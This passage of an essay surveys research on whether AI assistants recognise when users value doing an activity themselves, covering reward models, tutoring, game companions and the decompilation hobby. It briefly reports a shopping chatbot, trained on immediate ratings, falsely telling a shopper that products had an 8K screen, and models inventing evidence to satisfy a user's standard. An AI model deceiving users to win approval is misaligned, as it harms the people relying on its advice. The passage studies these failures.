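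Each program describes what the player has to do and how to score it, and may also describe how to set up the room and when the game ends. One participant's game involved throwing a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. This fits Suits's definition, since the prelusory goal is a block on the desk and the rules forbid the player from walking over and putting it there. Separate software can run such a program on a recording of someone's behaviour and work out their score, so the program serves as a reward function with memory.

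The participants' games had a lot in common. People proposed throwing balls and stacking blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls. When Davidson and colleagues broke the programs into 126 kinds of component, the five most common kinds accounted for almost half of all uses. But half of the kinds appeared only once, so people were also adding ideas of their own.

An observer could use these patterns to infer which rules people are likely to adopt. Davidson and colleagues trained a model to distinguish the participants' games from randomly damaged versions of them, then used it to search for new games. They collected 892 sets of ratings of real and generated games from 100 people.

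Raters found generated games about as fun and human-like as the participants' games when they were of the same general type as one of those games. Generated games of types that no participant had invented scored about 1 point lower than real games for fun and 1.4 points lower for human-likeness on a five-point scale. The model therefore seems to have learned what ordinary games are like, but to be less reliable about unusual ones. An observer that relied on it might recognize a throwing game quickly but miss a more original one.

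Davidson and colleagues suggest using their model as a prior for inferring goals, but they leave this for future work. An observer applying Bayes' rule with such a prior would need more evidence to infer that a child's rule was "go round the spiral exactly five times" than to infer that it was "go round the spiral".

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) makes a similar inference. It uses a language model to generate Python programs that could explain an agent's behaviour so far, then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to those that predict it best. These programs describe how the agent decides what to do next, which need not include what it wants. The rule "At the gondola station, take the path" would predict every climb the walker makes, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to offer the walker a ticket.

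A program in Davidson and colleagues' format would be more useful, because it would separate the goal of reaching the summit from the rule against riding. But it would still leave out why the person plays. Participants received $10, plus a $2 bonus for a suitable game. Someone who threw blocks from the rug for the money and someone who did it for fun could have the same program.

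## What reward models trained on finished answers miss

Chatbots learn what people want mostly from comparisons of answers, rather than from watching what people do. Suppose a crossword solver asks a chatbot for help with the clue "Patient fisher", whose answer has five letters, with E as the second. The chatbot could reply "HERON" and explain how herons catch fish, or it could suggest thinking of an animal instead of a person. The hint would suit someone who wants to solve the puzzle themselves, but a reward model will probably score the full answer higher.

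### From comparisons to scores

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same request and ask a rater to choose the better one in each pair. The reward model is often a language model itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that developers remove the model's final layer and add one that outputs a single number. Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, give the usual formula for how scores relate to choices:

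P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the request, y⁺ is the answer the rater chose, y⁻ is the answer they rejected, and r is the score. The logistic function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. This is the noisy-choice model with two options and β set to 1, so an answer that scores 1 point higher again has a 73 percent chance of being chosen.

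Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log P. Suppose the reward model starts by scoring the hint 1 point above "HERON", but the rater picks "HERON". Under those scores, that choice had a probability of 27 percent, so the loss is 1.31. Reversing the two scores would reduce the loss to 0.31. If four raters in five prefer "HERON", the average loss is lowest when its score is about 1.39 points higher than the hint's.

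Only the difference between the two scores matters, because adding 10 points to both doesn't change any probability. So these comparisons cannot show whether the solver would have been happier with neither reply. To find that out, developers would have to include "no reply" as an option.

### What the rater cannot see

The formula allows for process value. A rater who knew that the solver wanted to work out the word could choose the hint, and the reward model would learn from that choice. But the rater usually isn't the solver. They see only the request and the two replies, and the request could just as easily have come from someone who only wants to finish the puzzle. "HERON" is correct and complete, and reading it spoils nothing for the rater, who was not looking forward to working it out.

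Asking solvers to do the rating would only partly help, because each comparison counts equally, however much the solver minds the result. Suppose the full answer is worth 1 more than the hint to 70 percent of solvers, and 5 less to the other 30 percent because it spoils the clue. On average, the hint is better by 0.8. But if solvers choose according to the formula, the first group picks the full answer 73 percent of the time and the second almost never does, so the full answer wins about 51 percent of the comparisons. The reward model will then score it slightly higher, and a chatbot trained only to maximise the score will give everyone the full answer.

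Raters also judge a reply before anyone has acted on it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in chatbots that advise shoppers, with another language model playing the shopper and rating the advice. When the ratings came straight after the conversation, training raised satisfaction while the real value of the shoppers' decisions fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K screen resolution the shopper needed, when neither did. When the rater first saw a simulated result of the purchase, both satisfaction and real value rose.

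A similar delay would help less with the crossword, because the rater would see a completed grid after either reply, and it would look like a success. The simulation would have to include how the solver felt about being told the word. In the shopping experiment, the value of a purchase depended only on whether the product met the shopper's requirement and how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product.

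Changing the question that raters answer can make more difference. Petukhova and Kochmar had four annotators compare tutors' replies to students who had made mistakes in maths. The annotators agreed to rank guiding a student step by step above giving away the solution, unless guidance had already failed. A general-purpose reward model chose the same reply as the annotators in 64 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model about a sixteenth of its size, trained for this purpose, reached 74 percent. The test had only 414 pairs, but it suggests that comparisons can teach a model to prefer hints. However, the annotators wanted hints that would help students learn, and crossword solvers may want hints for other reasons.

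### Whole conversations and the cost of effort

Scoring one reply at a time can discourage a chatbot from asking a question or giving a hint that would pay off later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, address this by scoring each reply according to how the rest of the conversation is likely to go. A second language model plays the user, and the method averages the reward over several simulated continuations. The reward for a whole conversation t is approximately:

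R(t, g) = S(Extract(t), y_g) − min(λ · TokenCount(t), 1) + R_LLM(t)

Here g is the user's goal, y_g is a reference solution, and Extract(t) is the final solution from the conversation. S measures how good that solution is, for instance by checking it against the reference. TokenCount(t) is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the user reads and writes. Each token lowers the reward by λ, up to a total of 1. R_LLM(t) is a score between 0 and 1 that another language model gives for qualities such as engagement.

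The table applies this formula to the crossword, with a λ of 0.001 and invented engagement scores.

| Conversation | Correct word | Token penalty | Engagement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer at once, 50 tokens** | 1 | −0.05 | 0.4 | 1.35 |
| **Hints, solver finds the word, 400 tokens** | 1 | −0.40 | 0.7 | 1.30 |
| **Hints, solver gives up, 400 tokens** | 0 | −0.40 | 0.7 | 0.30 |

Giving the answer immediately scores highest even if the hints work. If they work half the time, hinting averages 0.80. The first term is 1 whether the solver or the chatbot found the word, so it cannot include the value to solvers of finding it themselves.

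The penalty applies only to conversation, so a solver could read one short hint and then think for 20 minutes without using any tokens. The main thing counting against the hint is then the chance that she never finds the word, which may not bother someone who enjoys trying. The engagement score comes closest to process value, but it measures engagement with the assistant, so it would probably favour a chatty assistant over one that leaves her alone with the puzzle.

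This reward makes sense for the tasks Wu and colleagues chose, which were editing documents, writing code and solving maths problems. People who wrote documents with the resulting assistant were more satisfied and spent about 10 percent less time. The reward could also suit the crossword solver if a designer gave the simulated user the goal of finding the word herself and rewarded conversations in which she did. But the designer would have to think of that goal first and decide how many simulated users should have it.

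Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, penalize user effort more directly. Their agents fix software or do web research for a simulated user, who makes a vague request and has a precise version that the agent can't see. The reward is the sum of scores for completing the task, limiting the effort that the agent's questions require, and following the user's preferences about the interaction. If the user can answer every question from the hidden request, the agent earns a bonus of 0.05. It loses 0.1 for a question that makes the user think but gets no useful answer, and 0.5 for one that requires the user to do more work, such as reading documentation.

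Few people who want a bug fixed would object to this. But a good crossword hint is often a question that makes the solver do more work, and this reward would penalise such a question ten times as heavily as it rewards an easy one. The part of the reward for personal preferences could offset that penalty, because each preference has its own scoring rule, and a designer could add one for users who don't want to be told the answer.

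Two training objectives make similar assumptions. *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (2026) counts the actions that involve the user and tries to avoid unnecessary ones, though it warns that simply penalising them can make the agent worse at its task. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) rewards an assistant for identifying a hidden, fixed intention and penalises it for its own tokens and for unhelpful questions. Turning these penalties into rewards would be a poor way to represent process value, because an assistant could then score higher by wasting people's time.

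### Protecting the user's own work

Tutoring systems offer a better approach. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) train a tutor on conversations with a simulated student. After each conversation, the student attempts a new problem of the same kind, seeing only its own messages from the conversation. If the student's success rate on such problems rises from 40 to 70 percent, the tutor's score is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5, half the possible improvement.

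Giving away the solution does not raise this score, but a tutor trained without a rule against it still did so in 61 percent of conversations. Macina and colleagues explain that training does not remove a behaviour that does not lower the score. They therefore gave the tutor a fixed penalty whenever it handed over the solution or said something false, however much the student learned.

A ban on handing over solutions would protect the crossword solver too, but it would annoy anyone who only wants the answer. The test on a new problem would help her less. She may never try another clue like this one, and if she did, solving it would not show whether she had enjoyed the first. Training a tutor this way could also lead it to replace a long struggle with an easier lesson that taught as much, even for someone who wanted the struggle.

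### Other meanings of "process"

Despite their name, process reward models don't solve this problem, because the process they score is the AI system's own reasoning. An outcome reward model scores only the final answer to a maths problem, while a process reward model scores each step that led to it. For the crossword, it could check that "HERON" has five letters, that the second is E, and that herons fish patiently, but a chatbot could score well on every step and still spoil the puzzle.

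Researchers have also begun to study how people want an assistant to work. *ProcessPrefBench* (Yang and Liu, 2026) defines process preferences as a person's reusable standards for how work should be done, such as what counts as evidence or how deep an explanation should go. In one case, a user corrected an assistant in April for analysing a product by market share rather than by who used it and how. Six weeks later, the same user asked about a different product without repeating the instruction. The benchmark tests whether a model given the April conversation will apply the standard to the new request.

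Yang and Liu built 66 such cases from three months of real conversations between AI assistants and two knowledge workers, one of whom co-wrote the paper. One user supplied 52 of the cases. Three models answered each request under several conditions, including with no history, with the full earlier conversation, and with a short statement of the preference that the model had extracted from that conversation. A separate model scored how well each answer followed the preference, from 0 if the answer ignored it to 2 if it changed the substance of the answer.

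The full conversation raised the average score by 0.204 and the extracted preference raised it by 0.244, with no reliable difference between the two. The highest average for any model was 1.23 out of 2. Both kinds of history also increased the share of answers containing made-up evidence, from 5.8 percent to 10.1 percent with the full conversation and 10.4 percent with the extracted preference. In two examples the paper describes, the model invented the kind of specific evidence that the user's standard required.

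These results come from two people. Human annotators checked only 30 answers, and they agreed with each other more than with the scoring model. The researchers also chose the relevant conversation in advance, so the models never had to find it.

A person can have process preferences in this sense without any process value. The user in the April case cares how the assistant analyses a product but may be happy not to do the analysis themselves. The two overlap when someone tells an assistant never to reveal a crossword answer unless she asks twice. She sets this standard for the assistant's work because she values solving the puzzle herself. The modest gains in *ProcessPrefBench* suggest that if she gives this instruction only once, in April, the assistant might not follow it in June.

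### Users who have not decided what they want

The simulated users in these training methods have a goal from the start, but Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* that real users often don't. Someone who asks a chatbot for an essay may not yet know what they want to argue. They might have found out by making an outline, but a chatbot that returns a polished draft makes that choice for them. Jo and colleagues think that even methods that train assistants to ask questions treat the user's intention as something fixed that the assistant only has to uncover.

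They describe three ways this can go wrong. In premature execution, the assistant carries out a request before the user has worked out what they want. In false satisfaction, the user is pleased at first but worse off later. In anchoring, an early suggestion limits what the user goes on to consider.

To illustrate the problem, the researchers tried 11 requests on CollabLLM and on Star-Gate, another system trained to ask questions. In one, a middle-school student had written a program to add the numbers from 1 to 10, but it printed 9. CollabLLM corrected the line that printed the wrong variable, without explaining that the loop also stopped one number too early. Star-Gate asked the student which aspects of the code were most interesting. The examples do not show how common these failures are, because the researchers wrote the requests and judged the replies themselves, and CollabLLM asked sensible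 questions in several cases.

Jo and colleagues also propose a formula for measuring premature execution:

M = Σ eₜ · (1 − cₜ) · Bₜ

For each turn t of the conversation, eₜ is how strongly the assistant commits to a particular result, cₜ is how clear the user is about what they want, and Bₜ is how much revision the assistant's reply causes later. Both eₜ and cₜ run from 0 to 1. For the crossword, the measure M is 0 because "HERON" is correct and nobody has to revise it. M would also be 0 for a solver who knew exactly what she wanted, since cₜ would be 1, so it would not detect that the puzzle had been spoiled for her.

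Jo and colleagues' measure of false satisfaction might catch it. It is the drop in a user's satisfaction between the end of the conversation and some later time. If a solver rated the chatbot 5 out of 5 on Sunday night and 3 on Monday morning, her false satisfaction would be 2. But somebody has to ask her on Monday, and they say such follow-up data is rarely available.

This argument applies better to crafts than to crosswords, because a crossword solver usually knows what she wants even if she doesn't say it, while people doing crafts may not have decided which help they would accept. If a knitter asks a vague question about sleeves and an assistant gives her a finished pattern, she may accept it without considering whether she wanted to design her own.

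Jo and colleagues consider the objection that assistants should minimise users' effort because people like quick replies. They concede that making people slow down and reflect can be paternalistic. This worry is weaker when the user wants the effort, as the solver does, but an assistant can't tell from her question about the clue that she wants it.

### Do models lack the concept of play?

If chatbots had no concept of play, raters who preferred hints might teach them only a habit of giving hints. One experiment suggests that recent models have at least something like that concept. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 separate agents based on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each spent 30 hours there with no task or score, and a program prompted it to continue whenever it stopped.

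The agents made up challenges with needless rules. One built a monument, placed eight cubes around it, and set out to hop around it from cube to cube without touching the ground. It could presumably have walked, so the rule was an unnecessary obstacle in the sense of Suits, whom Cloos and colleagues cite. Another agent had recorded 50 juggling catches in a row when it noticed that the catches had happened too fast for the cube to have left its hands. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter criteria, which an agent that cared only about the number would have had no reason to do.

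The agents' starting instructions described them as curious and easily bored, which may have encouraged some of this behaviour. They had also learned from human writing that includes many descriptions of games. Cloos and colleagues describe what the agents did, but do not claim to know what caused it or whether the agents enjoyed it.

The study does not test whether a model can recognise play in a user, because each agent was alone on its island and nobody asked it for help. A model that invents rules for itself might still treat a puzzle solver's question as a request for the answer. But the agents' behaviour does make it less likely that a missing concept of a game is why chatbots spoil puzzles. A better explanation seems to be that training rarely rewards them for using the concept. The tutoring research supports this, since models gave more hints or preferred them once the training signal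 favoured hints. Developers can also ask for restraint in their written guidance for models, but a reward that favours full answers would work against that guidance.

No published test from 2026 seems to measure whether assistants recognise that a user is playing. The closest, *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), showed four language models and 25 people a simulated student's attempts at 30 brain teasers, a few words at a time. Each could interrupt once with advice. The models interrupted in 94 percent of trials, on average about a quarter of the way through, while people interrupted in 74 percent, about three quarters of the way through. When the models interrupted, they gave away the full solution 14.2 percent of the time, compared with 5.4 percent for people.

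On the six teasers that the student would have solved alone, the models interrupted 72 percent of the time and people 37 percent. When the models first saw the whole attempt and whether it was right, they never interrupted a student who was going to succeed. A separate group of people still interrupted such students 40 percent of the time, sometimes just to offer praise. So these models could hold back, but apparently only when the student was going to get the right answer. Someone who does brain teasers for fun may prefer to be left alone even if she is going to fail.

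Teo and colleagues presented the task as teaching, and their students were language models, which don't solve brain teasers for enjoyment. The four models they tested as teachers are also older than the best models available at the end of 2026. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) similarly found that models scored relatively low on protecting users' own planning and judgment. However, it warns that some of the lowest scores may reflect problems with its scoring, and it did not cover the special learning modes in some products.

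A test of whether assistants recognise play could follow Chu and Schulz, who gave children the same task for a practical purpose and as a game. A chatbot would receive the "Patient fisher" clue in two conversations. In one, the user has spent all afternoon on a puzzle and has three clues left. In the other, an editor is checking the solutions page before it goes to the printer. To pass, the chatbot would have to give the solver a hint and the editor the answer.

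## What happens when an assistant takes over the activity

A crossword solver who wants a hint but gets the answer, "HERON", loses the chance to solve one clue. An assistant that can act could fill in the whole grid, and researchers have begun to test how people react when a machine takes over that much of an activity. Their experiments are small and mostly measure workload, enjoyment or the feeling of being in control, none of which is quite the same as the value people place on the process.

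### A game that plays itself

*What Can I Do for You* (Zhang, Zhao and Simeone, 2026) describes a virtual reality puzzle game in which the player opens a locked door by pushing five coloured stones onto circles of the same colour. A companion character, which runs on the language model GPT-4, can talk to the player and push stones too. Twenty-four people each played in four modes, in an order that varied between groups.

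After each mode, the players rated their workload on a scale from 0 to 20. They also answered a short questionnaire on enjoyment, challenge, autonomy, immersion and several other qualities of the experience. At the end, they named their favourite mode.

| Mode | Who plans | Who pushes the stones | Workload | Experience | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No help** | Player | Player | 7.23 | 5.47 | 3 |
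| **Commands** | Player | Companion, when told to | 5.59 | 6.16 | 10 |
| **Discussion** | Companion proposes, player agrees | Both | 5.06 | 5.89 | 11 |
| **Full automation** | Companion | Companion | 3.69 | 2.61 | 0 |

Players gave full automation by far the lowest score, and none chose it as their favourite. A model based only on outcomes would recommend it, because the door can open in every mode and full automation takes the least effort.

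Participants did not object to saving effort in general. Going from no help to commands cut the workload by 1.64 points and raised the experience score by 0.69. Going from discussion to full automation cut the workload by a similar amount, 1.37 points, but lowered the experience score by 3.28. A model that only subtracts a penalty for effort would score both changes as improvements.

The size of the drop may be misleading, though. Players also gave full automation lower marks for how the game looked and sounded, although the scene was the same, perhaps because bored players mark everything down.

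Zhang and her co-authors also interviewed the players and sorted them into types. Nine were task-oriented, or mainly interested in getting things done, and many of these rarely played games. Five of them preferred commands, three preferred discussion and one preferred no help. Of the eight players who cared most about stories, five preferred discussion, two preferred no help and one preferred commands. Three of the five competitive players preferred commands and two preferred discussion. One of the two social players preferred commands and the other preferred discussion.

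Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these groups are too small to support conclusions about types of player. Still, none of the task-oriented players, who most resemble the person in an outcome-only model, wanted the companion to do the whole task. One player complained that talking to the companion took longer than finishing the game would have.

### Losing the challenge or having nothing to do

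Full automation removed the challenge and left the players with nothing to do except watch. One said it was "more like an experience or guidance than a game". An assistant's designer would want to know whether the harm came from losing the challenge or from having nothing to do, because giving the person a small job easily fixes the latter.

The two middle modes offer a rough answer. With commands, players kept the planning but could hand over the pushing. With discussion, they kept some of the pushing but the companion suggested the plan. Neither mode scored worse than playing alone, and commands scored clearly higher, though the difference for discussion could be due to chance. Players could therefore give up much of either the thinking or the moving without enjoying the game less, which suggests that having nothing to do was the bigger problem.

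This may be true only of easy games. Several players said they could have solved the puzzle without help, so the help took away little of the challenge. If an app dictated every answer in a hard crossword and left the solver to write in the letters, she would have plenty to do but would probably not enjoy it.

Part of the improvement over playing alone may also come from the novelty of having a companion, which could wear off after the half-hour session. Commands and discussion let people talk to a character who understood them, and some players clearly liked the company. A better test would use a silent companion that does either all the planning or all the pushing and leaves the other to the player.

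Players also wanted some parts of games gone. One spent a lot of time on repetitive daily tasks in the role-playing game *Genshin Impact* and said that these chores drained their enthusiasm for it. An assistant that did the chores would presumably make the game better for this player. But it could not identify the chores by how much time the player spent on them, since the player did them every day.

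### Help with money at stake

In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), Luo, Caetano and colleagues had 66 people play Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars back and forth on a small grid until a red car can get out. They divided the players into three equal groups. One group had no help. Another could press a button and choose how many moves the AI should make. In the third, the AI stepped in after a period of inactivity that each person had set beforehand.

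Each puzzle came with a budget of $3, which shrank by one cent every second and by five cents for every move the AI made. Participants received the average of what they had left as a bonus. The AI always followed a shortest solution from the current position. Even so, people with help did not get significantly further through the puzzles than people without it, and the group with the timer kept less money than the group with no AI.

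People in the timer group rated the AI as more helpful than people in the button group did (5.0 versus 4.1 on a seven-point scale). The difference was statistically clear only after the researchers adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had got. They did not ask whether the help made the puzzles more or less enjoyable.

The bonus also gave people a reason to free the red car even if they disliked puzzles, like Hurka's golfer who plays only for money. The 22 people in the group without AI gave answers that are more informative about process value, because the researchers asked them what help they would have liked. Fifteen wanted small nudges or clues, often no more than a single move. One wanted a limit on hints because they "take away the satisfaction of solving". Participants thought they should keep control of more than 80 percent of the moves, though one would have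 handed over the whole puzzle when stuck.

The people who had an AI relied on it more heavily than this. It stepped in on about 70 percent of the puzzles in each group. On those puzzles it made an average of 24 moves for the button group and 21 for the timer group, or about six each time it stepped in. These were different people, the AI could not give clues, and delay cost them money. Still, the contrast suggests that an observer should be careful with both kinds of evidence. Someone answering a questionnaire may describe the kind of solver they would like to be, and someone losing a cent a second may accept help they would refuse if they had no reason to hurry.

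Luo and colleagues also found that people in the button group usually paused before asking for help, and the typical pause was longer than about 92 percent of the same person's other pauses on that puzzle. An assistant might therefore learn to treat a long pause as a request. That would be reasonable when thinking costs money, but a crossword solver may stare at a clue for ten minutes because she enjoys thinking about it.

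Help can also interrupt a person's thinking without giving them anything they understand in its place. Eight of the 44 people who had an AI complained that some of its moves looked random or pointless, although every move was on a shortest route to the solution. Five participants asked for explanations. After six moves she can't follow, a player is closer to the exit but may have lost her plan.

### Feeling in control

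Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling that one's own actions are causing what happens. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, measured it in 24 people who used a joystick to guide a robot arm towards an object. The arm's direction was a mixture of what the person and the robot wanted:

a_output = α · a_robot + (1 − α) · a_user

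Here a_user is the direction the person pushes the joystick, a_robot is the direction straight to the object, and a_output is the direction the arm moves. At α = 0 the person steers alone, and at α = 1 the robot does. The person controls the speed throughout, so the arm stops if they let go.

If a person pushes forward while the robot's command is to go left, the arm moves about 18 degrees left of the push when α is 0.25, 45 degrees when it is 0.5, and 72 degrees when it is 0.75. If the push and the command point the same way, α makes no difference. People tended to report less control when the angle was larger, so the researchers propose using it to estimate a person's sense of agency while they work.

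As α rose, the arm took shorter paths but people felt less in control. The correlation between sense of agency and path length was 0.52. However, some people felt reasonably in control even when the robot did most of the steering and the path was close to the shortest.

People had something to do even at α = 1, because the arm moved only while they pushed the joystick, yet they still felt little control. Giving someone a small job may therefore prevent the boredom of watching, but it does not necessarily make them feel that they are doing the task themselves.

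People accepted help even though it weakened their sense of agency. In the second part of the experiment, they set α themselves with a dial while picking up a water bottle or a golf ball on a tee, and the researchers told them that speed did not matter. The average setting was near 0.5 in 54 percent of trials, near 1 in 20 percent and at 0 in 5 percent. The dial started at 0.5, and people did not move it during the task in two-thirds of the trials, so the preference for the middle may mostly reflect the starting position. But the robot did nearly all the steering four times as often as the person did all of it. Few people seem to have cared about picking up a bottle unaided, even though they could tell they were giving up control.

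People who depend on a robot arm might feel differently. Collier and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people with spinal cord injuries tried manual control and full autonomy over three weeks. Full autonomy took much less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher for manual control. They may have valued doing something for themselves, which would be process value. They may also have found that steering the arm was the only way to get it to do exactly what they wanted.

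### Other reasons for wanting control

People often want control over tasks they do not enjoy. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 adults under 35, 18 of them women, to imagine owning a household robot. There were four versions of the robot: one acted by itself, one learned from its owner's demonstrations, one was remotely controlled by a paid operator and one was remotely controlled by its owner. Participants rated how much agency they would feel with each version and then ranked the versions for various tasks.

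On a five-point scale, the researchers' model estimated a sense of agency of 3.4 for the robot the owner controls, 2.5 for the one the owner teaches and 1.5 for the one that acts by itself. The taught robot also works alone, so people expected to keep some sense of agency if they had decided how it should do the job. A knitter who designs a sweater and lets a machine make it might also keep some sense of agency, which could be enough if she values authorship but not if she values the knitting.

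For watering plants and fetching the mail, people mostly preferred a robot that acted by itself or one they had taught. When the robot had to prepare a snack for a child with allergies or fetch medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly wanted to control it themselves, and many said this was because a mistake would be serious. People can want control over a task to prevent mistakes, even if they don't enjoy doing it.

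The other two tasks were feeding the dog and playing a board game with an ill mother while the owner is out of town. Participants' most common first choice was again to control the robot themselves, but their reasons were more personal. One participant wanted whichever robot "best represents me", and another thought the mother would feel less lonely if a person was in control. A robot could play the game well on its own, but then the mother would not be playing with her child. These reasons are the clearest hint of process value in the survey, though Yang and colleagues chose the tasks to vary in risk and did not ask how enjoyable they were.

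The same ambiguity appears when people use AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, for the first time. The tasks were to plan a short holiday, prepare slides for a talk, or decide how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Some people wanted to help design every slide, while others were happy to let the agent choose the outline. The agents tended to work as if everyone wanted to be involved as little as possible.

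That assumption suited some people. When Operator asked one participant to log in to a slide-making website, the participant complained that the agent was "throwing the job back at me". Others wanted to choose their own flights, but mainly because they found their complicated preferences about times, stops and frequent-flyer miles hard to explain. Some did not trust the agent with a password.

A better agent could satisfy people who keep control because they distrust the current agent or can't explain what they want. It would make no difference to someone who thinks planning a trip is half the fun. Shome and colleagues did not try to distinguish these groups, and an assistant could not tell them apart only by seeing a user take back control. But as agents become more reliable, people who want control only to prevent mistakes should hand over more. Those who still do the work themselves will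 be more likely to value the process.

### Knowing that a machine could do it

In *Why Put in This Much Effort?*, Tran, Harper and Price (2026) interviewed 13 engineering students taking an introductory programming course. The students had to write programs but could use AI for some kinds of help. Eight said they felt less accomplished after using it. This feeling seemed stronger among students who had AI write their code than among those who used it to explain or find errors. One student thought that using it "a little bit" did not reduce the sense of accomplishment at all.

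A few students enjoyed programming more with AI. One liked working with it on personal projects. Another found looking for errors less tedious, because a quick answer let him get back to solving the problem, which was the part he liked. But a different student in the same course said solving a bug in a dream was the most excited he had been about any course that semester. An assistant that fixed bugs automatically would help the student who found debugging tedious, but it would keep the other from solving them himself, which he enjoyed.

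Six students who had been motivated to do the work said it felt less worthwhile because AI could do it, whether or not they used AI themselves. One student, who found coding exciting, said it was "kind of demoralizing" to spend so long on something AI could do in three seconds. Like the finding about charity runs, this supports the worry that offering a gondola ticket could spoil a climb for someone who turns it down.

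However, some students found ways to protect what they enjoyed. The one who found coding demoralizing tried to focus on what she was learning. Another rarely used AI. Getting the program faster didn't matter to this student, who had no objection to AI writing code but said, "I want to code too!"

Twelve of the 13 students said both that they valued learning through effort and that AI tempted them to avoid it. Seven kept their use of AI within limits that matched their values. Five used it in ways they thought were bad for their learning, such as pasting in an error message and copying the corrected program.

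A preference inference method would have difficulty with these five students. An assistant that learned from their requests would infer that they wanted finished code and would supply it sooner next time. A standard method goes wrong in the mountain example because the walker refuses the easy way, but it would go wrong here because the students accept it. The same problem arises with Evans and colleagues' character who gives in to donuts, and an assistant would need a model of temptation to recognize it.

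The interviews can't show how common these reactions are. The students volunteered for a little extra credit. Before the main questions, they watched a one-minute video of AI writing code, and the interviewer then asked how AI had affected their enjoyment, confidence and effort. The video and the questions may have encouraged them to mention effects they would not otherwise have noticed. The students also wanted to learn a skill and get good grades, so some of what they missed was a result of the work rather than the work itself.

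### The hobbyists of decomp.dev

The people in these studies were mostly doing or imagining tasks set by a researcher or teacher. Few had chosen a hard way to do something over an easier one. Small experiments like these may therefore underestimate how much a keen hobbyist would mind an assistant taking over. They may also overestimate it, because someone who wants a result can easily say in a laboratory that they would rather do the work themselves.

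Decompilation is a hobby in which volunteers reconstruct readable, editable source code from a finished video game. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes Encounter, the administrator of the website decomp.dev, who wrote that decompiling even a moderately sized game used to take several people years. Recent AI models have made it far easier.

Decomp.dev, which dates from 2024, tracked such projects with progress bars to motivate contributors, according to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*. On October 15, 2026, Encounter announced that the site was closing because AI had broken the community side of decompilation. Watching the percentage rise had been fun when every fraction of a percent took real work, but the exercise had become "a hollow numbers game" in which some people paid for AI just to push the number up.

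The percentage worked like the green tokens in Nguyen's board game. Contributors cared about it for a while because trying to raise it gave them an absorbing struggle. An outcome-only model would treat the percentage as the benefit and the years of work as a drawback, so it would rate AI as an enormous improvement.

An assistant that assumed people who decompile games want the finished code would be right about many of them. Koebler explains that some players want the code so they can find glitches and finish games faster, while others want to modify games, preserve them or run them on new machines. They might all be glad to have the code sooner. But some people decompile games just for the challenge, and others want to understand how a favourite game works. The finished code is of little use to people who wanted the challenge, and those who wanted to understand the game would still have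 to study it.

VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) reports that Encounter objects to people who copy an unfinished project, complete the copy with AI and contribute little or nothing to the original. Encounter also objects to people who race to release a barely working version of a game while volunteers are still reconstructing the code. Encounter does not see AI itself as the main problem and thinks it can speed up the work considerably when people use it carefully.

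These people resemble Suits's cheats, but not exactly, because the hobby has no single rule about AI. Encounter says that some projects refuse it for legal or ethical reasons, some use it, and others object only to contributions that nobody has checked. As with knitting, an assistant can't tell from the name of the activity which help is acceptable.

The case also involves harm to people other than the AI's user, which none of the experiments tested. In the virtual reality game and the Rush Hour puzzles, the AI took over part of its user's activity. A person who uses AI to complete someone else's decompilation project may get exactly what they want, but the volunteers who were enjoying the work never asked for help. An assistant that considered only its user's reward function would count this as a success, even if it had inferred it perfectly. Some of the programming students described a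 milder version, in which their effort felt less valuable because classmates could get the same result with AI.

It is unclear how much of the hobby has ended. Rétrologie describes the closure of a public index, which does not stop anyone from continuing a project. McClure (2026), in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*, reports that some decompilation communities have given up altogether. Encounter's statement is one administrator's account, and it does not show how many volunteers lost interest because the challenge had gone and how many left because other people had taken their work.

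## Deciding what help to offer

An assistant often has to act before it knows whether someone wants a result or wants to do the work themselves. Its best choice then depends on how likely each possibility is and how much harm each wrong guess would do.

### Tell, hint or ask

Suppose someone asks an assistant about the clue "Patient fisher", and let q be the probability that she wants to work out the word herself. The assistant can tell her "HERON", give her a hint, or ask which she would prefer. The values in this table are invented.

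| | She wants the answer | She wants to work it out | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tell** | 1 | −3 | 1 − 4q |
| **Hint** | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 + 0.6q |
| **Ask first** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Asking is worth 0.8, because she then gets the right kind of help, worth 1, minus 0.2 for the interruption. Telling is best only when q is below 0.05, asking is best from there up to about 0.67, and hinting is best above that. If q is 0.3, the assistant is 70 percent sure she wants the answer, but it should still ask before giving it, because telling is worth −0.2 on average, a hint 0.58 and asking 0.8.

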